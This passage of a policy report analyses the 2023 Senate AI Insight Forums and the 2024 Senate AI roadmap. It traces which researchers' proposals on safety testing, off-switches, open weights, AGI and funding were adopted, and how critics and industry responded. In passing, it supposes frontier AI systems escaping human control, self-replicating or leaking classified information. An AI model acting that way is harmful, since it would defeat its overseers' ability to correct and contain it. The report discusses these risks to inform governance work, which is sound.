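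| Who must prove safety? | Bengio and Russell: the developer, to a regulator | The company, by its own standards | Ng: rules for risky applications. Casado: no licensing | Bourgon and Haven: developers, through mandatory tests |
| Who can order a stop? | Bengio and Russell: a regulator | The company | Neither proposed a power to stop model development | Bourgon: a federal agency. Haven: no named authority, but unsafe systems should go unused |
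| May developers release weights? | Bengio: a regulator decides. Russell: only with registration and shutdown code | Not addressed | Yes | Bourgon: keep smarter-than-human systems secure. Fidutam: worried about unregulated access |
| What should government fund? | Bengio: alignment research and public laboratories. Titus: risk baselines | No request | Ng: risk estimates by federal agencies | Bourgon: model testing and chip controls. Omaar: an institute to detect AGI |

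Bengio and Russell agreed with Kaplan and Mądry more about the danger than about who should make the final decision on a model's safety. All four wanted developers to test their models and take more precautions as the models became more capable. But if a company had nearly finished a model, its tests suggested the model might help someone make a biological weapon, and a competitor was about to release a similar product, Bengio's plan would require the company to convince a regulator that the model was safe. Anthropic's policy would leave the company to interpret the unclear result itself, and the company could also change the policy.

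Bourgon did not trust companies in that position. He wrote that the soaring value of AI companies gave them an almost irresistible incentive to continue, even when their systems posed severe risks. A voluntary policy also has no effect on companies that don't adopt it.

Company policies had some advantages in 2023. Anthropic's was already in force, while Congress had not drafted a licensing law. A company can revise its tests as soon as researchers find better ones, and its engineers know the model better than any official. Bourgon himself thought the government would need far more technical expertise before it could license frontier models.

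The two approaches could be combined if Congress turned safety levels like Anthropic's into law and let a regulator check the results. Kaplan called his policy a prototype, which is consistent with this. But he did not say whether Anthropic would accept a regulator that could overrule it, which mattered most to Bengio and Russell.

Playter pointed out that pressing a robot's emergency stop while it was climbing stairs could make it more dangerous, because it might fall on a person below. It is also hard to decide who should control the button. If anyone could press it, criminals could disable a police robot, but limiting access would require someone to choose who could use it and keep others out. Playter asked for federal leadership and standards on this, although he was among the least worried people at the forum.

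### Schumer's closing points

After the session Young told reporters that there were many gradations between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", and that senators needed both a vocabulary and a method for measuring them, according to the Washington Examiner. Schumer closed the forum with four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

1. AI could bring enormous benefits, but without proper management it poses immediate and long-term risks.
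2. Competition in the open-source community could help to make AI safer, but only if the leading developers become more open and build their systems in a more modular way.
3. The country must create and enforce guardrails so that unscrupulous companies don't start a race to the bottom. These should cover bias and disinformation as well as the long-term risks.
4. Alignment research is key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should help to ensure that it happens quickly and in the United States.

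The point about open source was the least likely to have everyone's agreement. It was close to Casado's position, but Bengio and Russell thought open release could make the dangers worse. Schumer stood by it after the meeting, telling reporters that open source had been a big part of every discussion (Weber, 2023, *Schumer stresses role of open-source AI development to avoid ‘doomsday’ scenarios*).

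Schumer asked for enforcement, which went further than the companies' voluntary policies. But he blamed the race to the bottom on unscrupulous companies, whereas Bourgon had argued that the financial pressure affected careful companies too.

The call for alignment research was the clearest gain for Bengio and Russell, and Kaplan could also support it. Ng considered the risk vanishingly small, so he is unlikely to have agreed that the research was key to reducing it, but he had no obvious reason to oppose it. Paying for research would not force any company to delay a model or any senator to choose between a regulator and a voluntary policy. Schumer did not suggest a budget for the research or name an agency to run it.

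## What the May 2024 Senate roadmap took from the researchers

The four senators published the roadmap on 15 May 2024 as advice to Senate committees. It has no legal force, so committees could turn its recommendations into bills, change them or ignore them. The recommendations take up about 17 of its 31 pages, and most of the rest list the participants and summarize the forums.

In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer described the roadmap as a foundation for the leaders of each committee. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he said. He hoped Congress would pass some legislation by the end of the year, and he did not want bills that were ready to wait for the others. He then reported in *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs* that he had met the chairs and urged them to send bills to the full Senate.

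He had sounded more ambitious in December. When the last forum ended, he said Congress would draft "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation", although he warned that it might not cover every issue (Lazzaro, 2023, *2023’s most pleasant surprise*). By early May he was saying that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*).

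The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group limited its recommendations to areas where it saw consensus. Two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree on the text, so one senator's objection may have been enough to weaken a proposal the other three liked.

### How 15 proposals fared

The table traces 15 of the researchers' proposals. A proposal counts as recommended if the Working Group supported the measure or something close to it. It counts as softened if the group asked committees to consider, explore or investigate the subject, or kept a much weaker version. It counts as absent if the recommendations contain nothing comparable.

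Some grades are close calls. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, Titus (2023) asked for empirical baselines so that researchers could tell how much a new AI model adds to a risk. The Working Group supported standard methods of testing for risk, but the word "baselines" appears only in its summary of the eighth forum. The table lists this proposal as recommended because setting a baseline requires standard testing methods.

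| Proposal | Researcher | Grade | Working Group's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| More federal money for AI research | Reif, Stoyanovich | Recommended | Spend at least $32 billion a year outside defense |
| National AI Research Resource | Venkatasubramanian | Recommended | Pass the CREATE AI Act and fund the resource |
| Evidence that AI works before agencies buy it | Narayanan | Recommended | Test and evaluate AI systems in federal purchasing |
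| Baselines for measuring risk | Titus | Recommended | Develop and standardize methods of testing for risk |
| Proof of safety before release | Bengio, Russell | Softened | Develop a framework for when to require evaluation before deployment |
| Compute threshold | Bengio | Softened | Consider rules based on capabilities instead, with proxies where tests fall short |
| Regulator decides whether developers may release weights | Bengio | Softened | Investigate open, closed and intermediate forms of release |
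| Hardware that blocks unsafe AI | Russell | Softened | Investigate whether security mechanisms on advanced chips are feasible |
| Urgent research on alignment | Bengio | Softened | Write legislation on research into AI risks in general |
| No black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists | Rudin | Softened | Explore "if and when" to require explainability |
| Mandatory disclosure of AI use | Stoyanovich | Softened | Consider legislation, including best practices for disclosure |
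| Commission and safety-net plan for AGI | Korinek | Softened | Explore long-term job displacement and develop a policy framework |
| Regulator's off-switch and power to halt development | Bengio | Absent | None |
| Tax on high-impact AI | Stoyanovich | Absent | None |
| Utility-style rules for cloud and AI companies | Sitaraman | Absent | None |

The four recommended proposals would pay for research, improve tests or make the government a more careful customer. None would stop a private company from releasing a product. The roadmap turned the proposals that would have restricted companies into questions for committees or omitted them. Privacy, which the table omits, is the main exception. The Working Group supported a strong, comprehensive federal privacy law, which would bind companies. Kofi Nyarko had asked for strict data protection, but so had many participants from outside universities.

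The senators put few conditions on the research money they proposed. They wanted emergency funding to close the gap between current spending and $32 billion a year. Their research priorities included transparency, explainability and privacy, which Stoyanovich also supported. But she wanted universities to lead this research, because she thought relying on AI companies for it would be like relying on oil companies for climate research. The senators named agencies to fund, such as the National Science Foundation, but reserved no share for universities or for safety, so most of the money could go to chips, robotics and new materials.

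The Working Group also described more agreement on the amount of funding than the written statements support. After the innovation forum in October, Schumer had said that almost all the experts wanted sustained investment. In the roadmap, the Working Group wrote that all the experts at that forum had agreed on at least the levels recommended by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence: $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. Rafael Reif, for one, had not recommended a precise level in his statement, though he may have agreed to these figures at the forum.

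### Who could stop a dangerous model

Bengio and Russell wanted developers to convince a regulator that a system was safe before releasing it. The Working Group instead encouraged companies to test their systems and hold back any that "cannot meet industry standards". It also asked committees for an analytical framework specifying when a model must be evaluated before deployment.

That framework is several steps away from requiring proof of safety. A committee would have to write it, conclude that some models need evaluation, and persuade Congress to require evaluation. Even then, a company might only have to run a test. If the test showed that a model gave some help to people trying to make a biological weapon, the company would still have met a duty to evaluate it, whereas Bengio would have kept the model off the market until a regulator was satisfied. Congress could block release after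 a bad result, but the Working Group did not suggest this.

Relying on industry standards is closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI were doing in December, when each set safety standards for its own models. The senators did not specify who would write the standards or who would check that companies met them.

The roadmap recommends nothing like the off-switch or the power to halt development that Bengio proposed. He also wanted governments to register and monitor advanced models, and the roadmap's nearest idea is a possible center where AI companies and the government would share information about risks. Banks and power companies already use such centers to warn one another about cyberattacks. A center could warn that a model had misbehaved, but it would not tell officials where every copy was, and they would need to know that to shut the model down.

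The roadmap has a counterpart to Russell's red line on revealing classified information, but not to his other two, on self-replication and defamation. The Working Group asked intelligence, defense and energy officials to help developers stop frontier models from "inadvertently leaking or reconstructing" sensitive or classified information. This is cooperation instead of a ban, but it would involve the officials who know what is secret. It also covers a danger Russell had not mentioned, that a model might work out a secret from public facts.

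The senators did consider strict control of AI models for another reason, asking committees to determine when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. Their example was the Department of Energy's treatment of Restricted Data, which mainly covers nuclear weapons and is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. The choice was surprising because Schumer had asked the December participants not to compare AI with nuclear power.

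Classification could stop a company from publishing a model's weights, a power Bengio wanted a regulator to have. It would protect the country from an enemy obtaining the model, but a classified system could still escape human control inside an American data center.

### Computation, open weights and chips

The Working Group noted that participants had proposed rules based on the amount of computation, the number of parameters or the way people use a system. It preferred a capabilities-based risk regime, which would cover small but dangerous models and would not go out of date as training became more efficient.

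But nobody can test a model's capabilities until its developer has at least partly trained it. Bengio wanted regulators to examine risky projects before full training, when a developer knows how much computation it plans to use but not exactly what the model will be able to do. He had described computation as a proxy, and the senators left some room for his approach by suggesting "proxy metrics" where tests could not measure capabilities directly. They did not name a metric, though, and meant proxies to be temporary.

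The Working Group added that the regime should protect proprietary information and allow continued innovation. Venkatasubramanian had warned that companies used claims about proprietary information to avoid showing their work. Depending on how a committee wrote the law, this condition could excuse companies from scrutiny or only require regulators to keep what they learned confidential. The Working Group was closer to his view on high-impact uses such as lending, where it wanted regulators to have access to information directly relevant to enforcing existing law.

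The senators asked committees to investigate the "full spectrum" of choices between closed and fully open release of AI models, such as showing a model's weights only to approved researchers. That request was more neutral than Schumer's favorable remarks about open source in December. The roadmap included neither the regulator with power to block releases that Bengio wanted nor the promise to protect open models that Martin Casado and their other defenders wanted.

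The recommendation on chips only partly overlaps with what Russell wanted, which was hardware that would not run an unsafe AI system. The Working Group asked committees to investigate whether security mechanisms on advanced chips were feasible, but it raised this as part of export controls. A chip that stopped working if someone smuggled it abroad would help enforce those controls, but it would not stop an American company from running an unsafe system at home. The technology might still help with both problems, since both require a tamper-resistant way of controlling chips.

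### Explanations, disclosure and jobs

The Working Group came closest to Cynthia Rudin's rule when it said that opaque AI "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of an automated system. One existing requirement of this kind is the rule that lenders must explain refusals. Rudin's rule could also apply to a bail tool in a county where no law requires an explanation, because it depends on whether someone can build an equally accurate interpretable model.

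The senators also asked committees to explore "if and when" to require explainability. A company could respond to such a requirement by keeping its black box and adding software that explains each decision afterwards, which Rudin opposed. She considered such explanations untrustworthy because they often misrepresent what the model did. To follow her advice, a committee would have to require that the models themselves be interpretable.

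This wording is also weaker than what Schumer said before the nine forums, because it leaves open whether to have a requirement at all. Capps, the co-founder of Howso, quoted Schumer's June 2023 speech, which called explainability perhaps the greatest challenge in AI and said "we do need to require companies" to build systems that let users understand an answer.

Stoyanovich wanted Congress to require disclosure of AI use and have an independent body enforce it. The Working Group asked committees to consider legislation on transparency, including best practices for when a business should disclose that a product uses AI. The group did not mention an independent enforcer. A business that ignored a best practice might face no penalty, much as New York City faced none for disclosing so few of its own systems.

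Stoyanovich had also asked for a comprehensive inquiry into AI's environmental effects, from making the hardware to running the models. The senators encouraged the Energy Information Administration, which collects federal energy statistics, to include data centers in its regular voluntary surveys. Such surveys would show how much energy some data centers use, but not the environmental effects of making their equipment.

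The Working Group made broad recommendations on work. It supported retraining and asked committees to consider changes to immigration law for skilled workers, both of which José-Marie Griffiths had wanted. It also encouraged efforts to consult workers, employers and others as developers build and introduce AI. For the longer term, it asked for "exploration" of how general-purpose AI could displace workers, followed by a policy framework.

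This wording covers the problem that worried Anton Korinek but omits the details of his plan. Korinek had proposed giving two named federal departments 12 months to design new forms of support, but the senators named no agency and set no deadline. They also wanted ways to "combat" displacement, while he thought people might need an income that did not depend on work. Schumer had gone further at the end of the workforce forum, saying government must help create guardrails to prevent job displacement.

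The roadmap leaves out Daron Acemoglu's main request, which was for government to redirect technology in favor of workers (*Written Comments for US Senate AI Insight Workforce Forum*, 2023). Its recommendations mostly help workers adapt to the technology that companies choose to build. It also leaves out his proposal to tax labor and machines equally.

### Where AGI and alignment went

The Working Group discussed AGI under national security rather than in the section on AI risks. In one recommendation, it praised the intelligence agencies' monitoring of AI that adversaries develop, including AGI, and asked committees to consider legislation to strengthen that monitoring. Huey-Meei Chang and William Hannas had also wanted better monitoring of China, but they proposed a new center that would work from public sources.

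Another recommendation applies to AGI anywhere. The senators acknowledged great uncertainty and a lack of agreement on what AGI means. They asked committees to:

1. define AGI more clearly, in consultation with experts
2. estimate how likely developers are to build it, and how great the danger would be
3. develop a policy framework based on that analysis

The next recommendation in the list is about using AI to manage space debris. Miller and colleagues classified the AGI item as an area for further study, not a legislative priority.

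Defining AGI is a problem, as the researchers' own statements show. Bengio defined it as systems that match or surpass people in "most or all knowledge work", while Russell required them to do so in every relevant dimension. A system that could do most office work but failed at some important mental task might be AGI under Bengio's definition but not Russell's. If a law gave regulators new powers once AGI existed, the definition could determine whether they could act in time.

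Estimating the danger is harder still. If one committee puts the chance of AGI within 20 years at 50 percent, and the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 10 percent, the overall risk is 5 percent. Another committee that chose 10 percent and 1 percent would get 0.1 percent, which is 50 times lower. The participants in the eighth forum disagreed at least this much, and the Working Group did not explain in its request how a committee should choose between such estimates.

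The order of the steps is also a difficulty, because a committee that follows the roadmap has to estimate the danger before it designs a policy that would change the estimate. Russell had refused to give a p(doom) because the danger depends on what people decide to do. The committee could instead make several estimates, such as one with no new rules and another with licenses for frontier models. The difference between them would show how much licensing might reduce the danger.

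The senators assigned AGI to the committees on defense and intelligence, and that choice probably matters too. Those committees mostly deal with foreign threats, so they may see AGI as something China could build first. Bengio and Russell were more worried that a developer in any country, including the United States, would lose control of it. In the section on AI risks, the senators asked committees to consider long-term risks but did not mention AGI or loss of control.

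Alignment received less attention than AGI in the roadmap, which never uses the word "alignment". "Align" appears twice, once about making transparency requirements fit with other rules and once, in the summary of the eighth forum, about AI systems that "align with democratic values". The same summary contains the only uses of "catastrophic" and "existential", and the word "extinction" does not appear in the roadmap.

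The change also appears in the names of the forums. Miller recorded that Schumer's June 2023 list of topics included "Transparency, explainability, and alignment" and "Guarding against doomsday scenarios". The title of the seventh forum kept transparency and explainability but replaced alignment with intellectual property and copyright. Alignment moved to the eighth, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In the roadmap, the Working Group called that session "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

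The roadmap does not use the word "alignment". The senators asked for legislation on research into the risks of various AI capabilities, and for funding for the AI Safety Institute. A committee could fund alignment research under either recommendation, but it could also spend all the money on bias or cybersecurity and still follow both. That choice would have been harder to defend if the senators had repeated Schumer's December statement that progress on alignment was "key to decreasing existential risk".

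The Working Group gave no reason for leaving the word out. The senators may have wanted plainer language, or some of them may not have accepted that AI posed an existential risk. The second explanation is plausible because the roadmap was limited to areas of consensus, and several participants in the December forum had put the risk at zero.

Bengio's plan for several public laboratories may have influenced the roadmap. The Working Group asked for legislation to "set up or participate in international AI research institutes" with like-minded allies. But the senators did not give the institutes a safety purpose like Bengio's, so an institute that worked only on faster chips would qualify.

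### Why overlap does not prove influence

The Working Group did not credit any participant with a recommendation. It attributed the $32 billion target to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but it described the forums only in general terms. When a recommendation matches a researcher's proposal, therefore, the researcher may have persuaded the senators, somebody else may have done so, or the senators may already have agreed.

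A roadmap recommendation could match a researcher's request without having come from it, as happened with the National AI Research Resource. Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked Congress in October 2023 to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the resource, and the Working Group recommended the same seven months later. But the bill already existed, since he named it in his statement. Its sponsors included Heinrich and Rounds, two of the group's four members, according to Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024). The investor John Doerr also supported the resource. Venkatasubramanian may have helped the sponsors win over colleagues, but he did not give them the idea.

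The call for baselines for measuring risk is more likely to reflect a researcher's influence. Titus told the senators that any measurement of risk would be incomplete without a baseline, and built much of his statement around this point. In its summary of that forum, the Working Group reported agreement on the need for "standard baselines for risk assessment". The wording is unusually close to his, and the idea is more specific than a general wish for safety. Titus also served on the biotechnology commission with Todd Young, who told reporters after the session that senators needed a method for measuring degrees of danger.

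But Titus was only one possible source. At the same forum, Andrew Ng asked federal agencies to calculate the risk properly, and Rocco Casagrande described an experiment that compared teams with and without an AI model. Both worked outside universities. Titus also used "baseline" to mean the risk that exists without the new AI model, while "standard baselines" could mean a minimum level of safety for every company. He probably influenced the summary, but it is much less certain that he changed a recommendation.

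The origin of the preference for a capabilities-based regime is even less certain. Titus wanted to measure what models could do, but so did Anthropic. Jared Kaplan had offered the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype for regulation, and OpenAI was writing a similar framework. The senators could have taken the idea from a company, a researcher or both.

Similar doubts apply to the recommendation on job displacement. Korinek, an economist, made the most detailed case for preparing for AGI, but Gaspard, of the Center for American Progress, also called for preparation at the same forum. He quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had told The Atlantic that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop."

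The AGI recommendation resembles Hodan Omaar's proposal for an AGI institute more than anything Bengio or Russell asked for, although the Working Group assigned much of the institute's proposed work to committees. Because Omaar doubted the danger and Bengio stressed it, the agreement to study AGI is weak evidence of which of them the senators believed.

Timing also does not always show whether the researchers influenced the roadmap. Schumer raised open model weights and super-intelligent AI at the eighth forum before any participant had spoken, which suggests that he did not first learn of those subjects there. However, participants had submitted written statements beforehand, so his staff may already have read Bengio's and Russell's. Both men had also testified to a Senate subcommittee in July. They could have influenced the roadmap without saying anything new at the forum in December.

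The forums were only one source of advice for the roadmap. Schumer mentioned "hundreds of meetings" as well as the nine forums, and the Working Group had organized three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified. Participants could reasonably see their own work in the roadmap. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, published an article about its "contributions" to it. The article linked a statement by OpenMined's director, Andrew Trask, to points that many participants in the seventh forum had agreed on. Trask was one of 19 people at that forum, and many of the others could have made the same claim.

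Researchers may also have had influence that the roadmap's text doesn't show. Capps told Lazzaro that he saw around 80 congressional staff members taking notes at the seventh forum. Some may have later used Rudin's arguments in a bill or a question at a hearing, even though her rule is not in the roadmap. Researchers may also have influenced what the senators left out. Tyler Cowen had warned in his Bloomberg column that licensing leads to political squabbling, and the recommendations contain no licensing scheme for AI developers. But several investors opposed licensing too, so the omission is no better evidence of Cowen's influence than the CREATE AI Act is of Venkatasubramanian's.

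## How researchers, advocates and industry received the roadmap

At least three forum participants with university or institute posts responded to the roadmap within about a day. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Alondra Nelson were bitterly disappointed. Max Tegmark applauded the senators but wanted them to do more.

### Researchers who had taken part

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected 20 statements, mostly from civil society, the day after the roadmap's release. One was from Venkatasubramanian. He thought the forums could have led to laws that both supported research and protected people. Instead he saw giveaways for defense, large investments in very narrow technical research, and lip service to civil rights. He wrote that participant after participant had stressed the need for sociotechnical research, which studies AI together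 with the people and institutions that use it.

Jodi Forlizzi had asked for studies of how organizations introduce AI, and Rafael Reif wanted to involve social scientists and ethicists, but the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group included no social science among its research priorities. The list ranges from chips to smart cities, though nearly everything on it is technical. One exception elsewhere in the roadmap is its support for a bill to track how automation affects jobs.

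Venkatasubramanian also complained that the senators had ignored the executive branch's work, including Biden's executive order and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which he and Nelson had helped write. The roadmap names neither document, but he overstated the problem when he wrote that it didn't try to build on any of this work, because the senators asked committees to review forthcoming agency guidance and to build on federal transparency efforts. Lazzaro (2024) reports in *Senate AI group punts on regulation* that he felt "betrayed" because he and other AI ethicists had taken part in good faith despite their worries about industry influence.

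Nelson objected to the process as well as the result. She welcomed the attempt to reach bipartisan agreement early, but wrote that public benefit, corporate accountability and the protection of rights had been stripped out during a year behind closed doors. The sponsors of a major bill usually start with everything they want and negotiate some of it away. In her view, the roadmap "starts where many attempts at landmark legislation end", so the committees would begin bargaining from a text already weakened by compromise.

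"Stripped" is a little too strong. The Working Group wanted existing civil rights and consumer protection laws to apply to AI, and asked committees to consider whether developers needed clearer standards of liability. But apart from supporting a privacy law, it promised little new protection. It is harder to show that secrecy caused this, because the four senators would have had to compromise in public too and might have produced much the same text.

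Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, called the roadmap an important step and welcomed its recognition of the risks from AGI. He added that the United States was far behind Europe and urgently needed regulation. A month later his organization, the Future of Life Institute, published *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), which proposed ways to carry out the roadmap's recommendations and had chapters on testing advanced AI, liability, autonomous weapons and open-source models. Tegmark had asked for licensing in October 2023, but the senators did not recommend it, so he was praising the roadmap's direction more than its contents.

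Neither Miller and Hendrix's collection nor the main news coverage of the reaction includes anything from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan or Deborah Raji. Their absence is weak evidence of what they thought, since Miller and Hendrix warned that they could not include every statement. A group of advocates quoted Raji that month on Congress's failure to pass AI laws, but they took the quotation from an October 2023 article.

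### Checking the criticisms against the text

Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University who had not taken part in the forums, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. His count is correct if it includes "biased", which appears twice in the summary of the fourth forum. "Bias" itself appears once, in the recommendations. Nik Marda of Mozilla correctly pointed out that "space debris" appears just as often. Overton contrasted the three uses with 28 of "innovation". That count is also correct, but half of those uses are in headings or in the names of programs, bills and organizations.

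Word counts are a crude measure, because the senators also discussed the subject in other terms, such as "antidiscrimination laws" and "representative data". The roadmap's wording is better evidence for Overton's complaint. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) singled out the senators' statement that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", meaning that AI might harm some groups more than others. Participants in the fourth forum had described cases where this had already happened, such as the Optum hospital tool, but the senators presented it as a worry that some people had. They asked committees to explore effects on different groups, "both positively and negatively". Schumer was firmer when he later met the committee chairs, urging them to send the Senate legislation to "curb harmful bias".

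Other critics said the roadmap had omissions. The Hill reported that Amba Kak, co-executive director of the policy research group AI Now Institute, said on the day of the roadmap's release that she had not read many legislative proposals in it. Rumman Chowdhury, who had attended the first forum, told Roll Call (*Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*, 2024) that the senators should have addressed AI in criminal justice. The Washington Post's *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead* reported that the senators had not mentioned open source. The table shows whether these and similar claims are accurate.

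| Claim | What the roadmap contains | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Kak: few legislative proposals | Support for all or part of six bills, on subjects such as research, small-business loans and labor statistics | Only about regulation. As the senators describe them, none of the six would restrict AI developers |
| Janet Haven of Data & Society: suggestions to "consider" or "explore" | Mostly such requests, but also a direct call for legislation on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Mostly |
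| Chowdhury: AI in criminal justice left out | A mention in a forum summary, and a recommendation to expand police use of data analytics against drug trafficking | Yes |
| Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute: no mention of market concentration | Concern about startups' ability to compete, but nothing on the dominance of a few AI companies | Yes |
| Roll Call: no mention of extinction risks | No use of "extinction", but references to "doomsday scenarios" and existential risks | Only literally |
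| The Washington Post: no mention of open source | A request to study closed and open-source models | No |

Radsch's point matters for Ganesh Sitaraman's proposals, because a committee that followed the roadmap would have no particular reason to look at who owns cloud infrastructure. The omission Chowdhury pointed out is the most surprising, because criminal justice had been one of the main subjects of the fourth forum, and the roadmap's only recommendation on policing would give police more technology.

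### Praise from industry and some researchers

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM and a guest at the first forum, commended the senators and promised to "help bring this roadmap to life". BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, liked the emphasis on innovation. TechNet, which represents OpenAI, Google and Meta, welcomed the $32 billion for research. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, was pleased that the senators had not proposed a single federal agency to regulate AI.

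Venkatasubramanian found it telling that the people celebrating had always opposed governing AI and gained most from inaction. That fits O'Boyle's statement, but not every favorable response. BSA also supported the call for a federal privacy law, which would bind its own members. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, called the roadmap an "important start", and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* described it as carefully balanced. Richards (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations. Groups with very different aims could each find something to support in a list that long.

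Some researchers outside the forums preferred the Working Group's approach to that of the researchers who took part. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security liked the focus on what AI systems can do, rather than on proxies such as computing power. Bengio had wanted a compute threshold. Hopkins thought the Working Group's approach would control biological risks while leaving most work in AI and biotechnology alone. However, she thought it missed an opportunity to have Congress clarify who is liable for models with dangerous biological abilities.

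Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thought the senators had taken catastrophic risk too seriously. He approved of their plans for training workers and measuring AI's economic effects, but objected to new export controls and to the idea of classifying powerful AI systems like nuclear secrets, which he blamed on "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". Hodan Omaar, one of the skeptics at the December forum, viewed the roadmap favorably and thought it would help the United States avoid Europe's mistake of regulating AI before encouraging people to use it.

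Groups that worried about extreme risks were divided. Gastfriend (2024), in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*, called the roadmap an important step forward, much as Tegmark did. The Center for AI Policy argued in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* that a year had been long enough to consider the subject. The center had already written a model bill for a federal office that would collect information about dangerous AI and prepare to intervene. This proposal was much closer than the roadmap to what Bengio and Russell wanted.

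Chris Lewis of the consumer group Public Knowledge, who had attended the sixth forum, found gaps in the roadmap but hoped that the process had left senators better informed. Senators could have learned from the forums regardless of what the roadmap recommended, but low attendance by senators at most sessions would have limited this benefit.

### The stalling charge

Kak and Myers West, who ran AI Now together, wrote that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". In their view, there was already plenty of evidence for regulation, and the forums diverted the momentum into a closed process that industry dominated. Like Bengio and Russell, they wanted companies to have to show that products were safe before releasing them.

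On 20 May AI Now, Friends of the Earth and 11 other groups made the same charge in a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They thought it futile to analyze the roadmap in depth, so they offered an alternative agenda in 11 areas, with links to 206 sources. Several of their demands resemble points that researchers had made to the senators: proof that AI products work (Narayanan), a say for workers (Forlizzi) and action against monopolies (Sitaraman). One of the 13 groups was based at Princeton. Professors such as the linguist Emily Bender signed in support, but none of the 21 university researchers from the forums did.

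The shadow report claimed that the Senate had left out AI's environmental effects entirely. That is not quite true, because the Working Group wanted committees to address AI's rising energy demand, though its stated reasons were competition with China and the cost of energy, not the climate. The report also said that 41 percent of participants in the nine forums had ties to the technology industry. This figure appears to come from Miller's tally, which covered only the first six forums.

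Their main evidence of stalling was that Schumer had brought no AI bill to a vote of the full Senate in the thirteen months after April 2023, when he announced that he would lead the effort to write AI legislation. He had published two frameworks in that time, and as majority leader he controlled the Senate's schedule. They added that he had accepted more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the technology industry, and that dozens of his former staff had gone to work for technology companies.

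Schumer missed his own target of passing legislation within months, but the timeline doesn't show that the forums caused the delay. Committees could still work on bills during the forums, and the Rules Committee approved three on AI and elections on the day the roadmap appeared. Jalonick (2024) noted in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* that passing any AI law would be difficult in a divided Congress in an election year. Chowdhury, a critic of the roadmap, also thought the group was unlikely to have advanced specific legislation that year. The shadow report's example of Schumer blocking bills concerned antitrust legislation in 2022, before the forums existed.

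The donations and former staff suggest that companies had good access to Schumer, but they are not evidence that he designed the forums to cause delay. Kak and Myers West's phrase "functioned as" could be accurate even if he did not. A milder version of their charge is easier to defend, namely that the forums took up much of the leadership's attention for a year and the senators ended them without a regulatory bill of their own.

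### The Working Group's defense

Schumer answered the charge at the press conference on 15 May. "We're not deferring or delaying," he said, adding that the committees had always been the next logical step. His June 2023 speech gives this some support. He said then that committees "must continue to be the key drivers" of the response to AI, according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). But he also promised to work very hard on "comprehensive legislation", as FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer introduces AI policy framework, calls for ‘comprehensive legislation’* reported, so listeners could reasonably have expected more than advice to committees.

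He gave The New York Times a different reason, saying that AI was changing too quickly to regulate easily and "we didn't want to rush this". Lazzaro pointed out that the senators were in a hurry to spend $32 billion a year. In 2023, Schumer had used the speed of change as an argument for acting faster. Rapid change is a fair reason for caution about frontier models, whose abilities in a year's time are hard to predict, but a poor reason to wait on the software that screens job applicants or scores defendants. Much of that software, as Narayanan had told the senators, relies on fairly simple statistics.

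The four senators also argued that agreement had to come first. Todd Young told reporters, "Where vagueness was required to come to an agreement, we embrace vagueness." Venkatasubramanian replied that this amounted to saying "the status quo is just fine". Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Schumer who had since lobbied for Adobe, said the aim was to satisfy the 80 percent of stakeholders in the middle. He thought the group had done so, but cited no survey. Of the 20 statements that Miller and Hendrix collected, only Omaar's and O'Boyle's were clearly favorable, but most of the collection came from civil society, so it would not be a fair test of Babin's claim.

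Vague wording can be useful if it keeps people negotiating until they settle the details, but the four senators left the details to committees. A committee had the advantage of being able to approve a bill by majority vote. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome opposition in the full Senate, so a committee that wrote strict rules for AI companies would still have to find the agreement that the Working Group had not.

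## What Congress did with the recommendations, 2024 to 2026

By December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of the researchers' proposals for restricting AI developers. The Republican-led Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to pass limits on it, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Proposals on research, testing and government purchasing made more progress, but mostly through executive action, which a president can reverse without a vote in Congress.

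| Proposal and researcher | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (Venkatasubramanian) | A pilot exists. The last recorded step on the CREATE AI Act is a House committee's approval in June |
| Much more money for AI research (Reif, Stoyanovich) | Congress did not pass the emergency funding that the roadmap proposed |
| Evidence before agencies buy AI (Narayanan) | White House instructions require agencies to test high-impact systems |
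| Baselines for measuring risk (Titus) | A renamed federal center tests models if developers agree |
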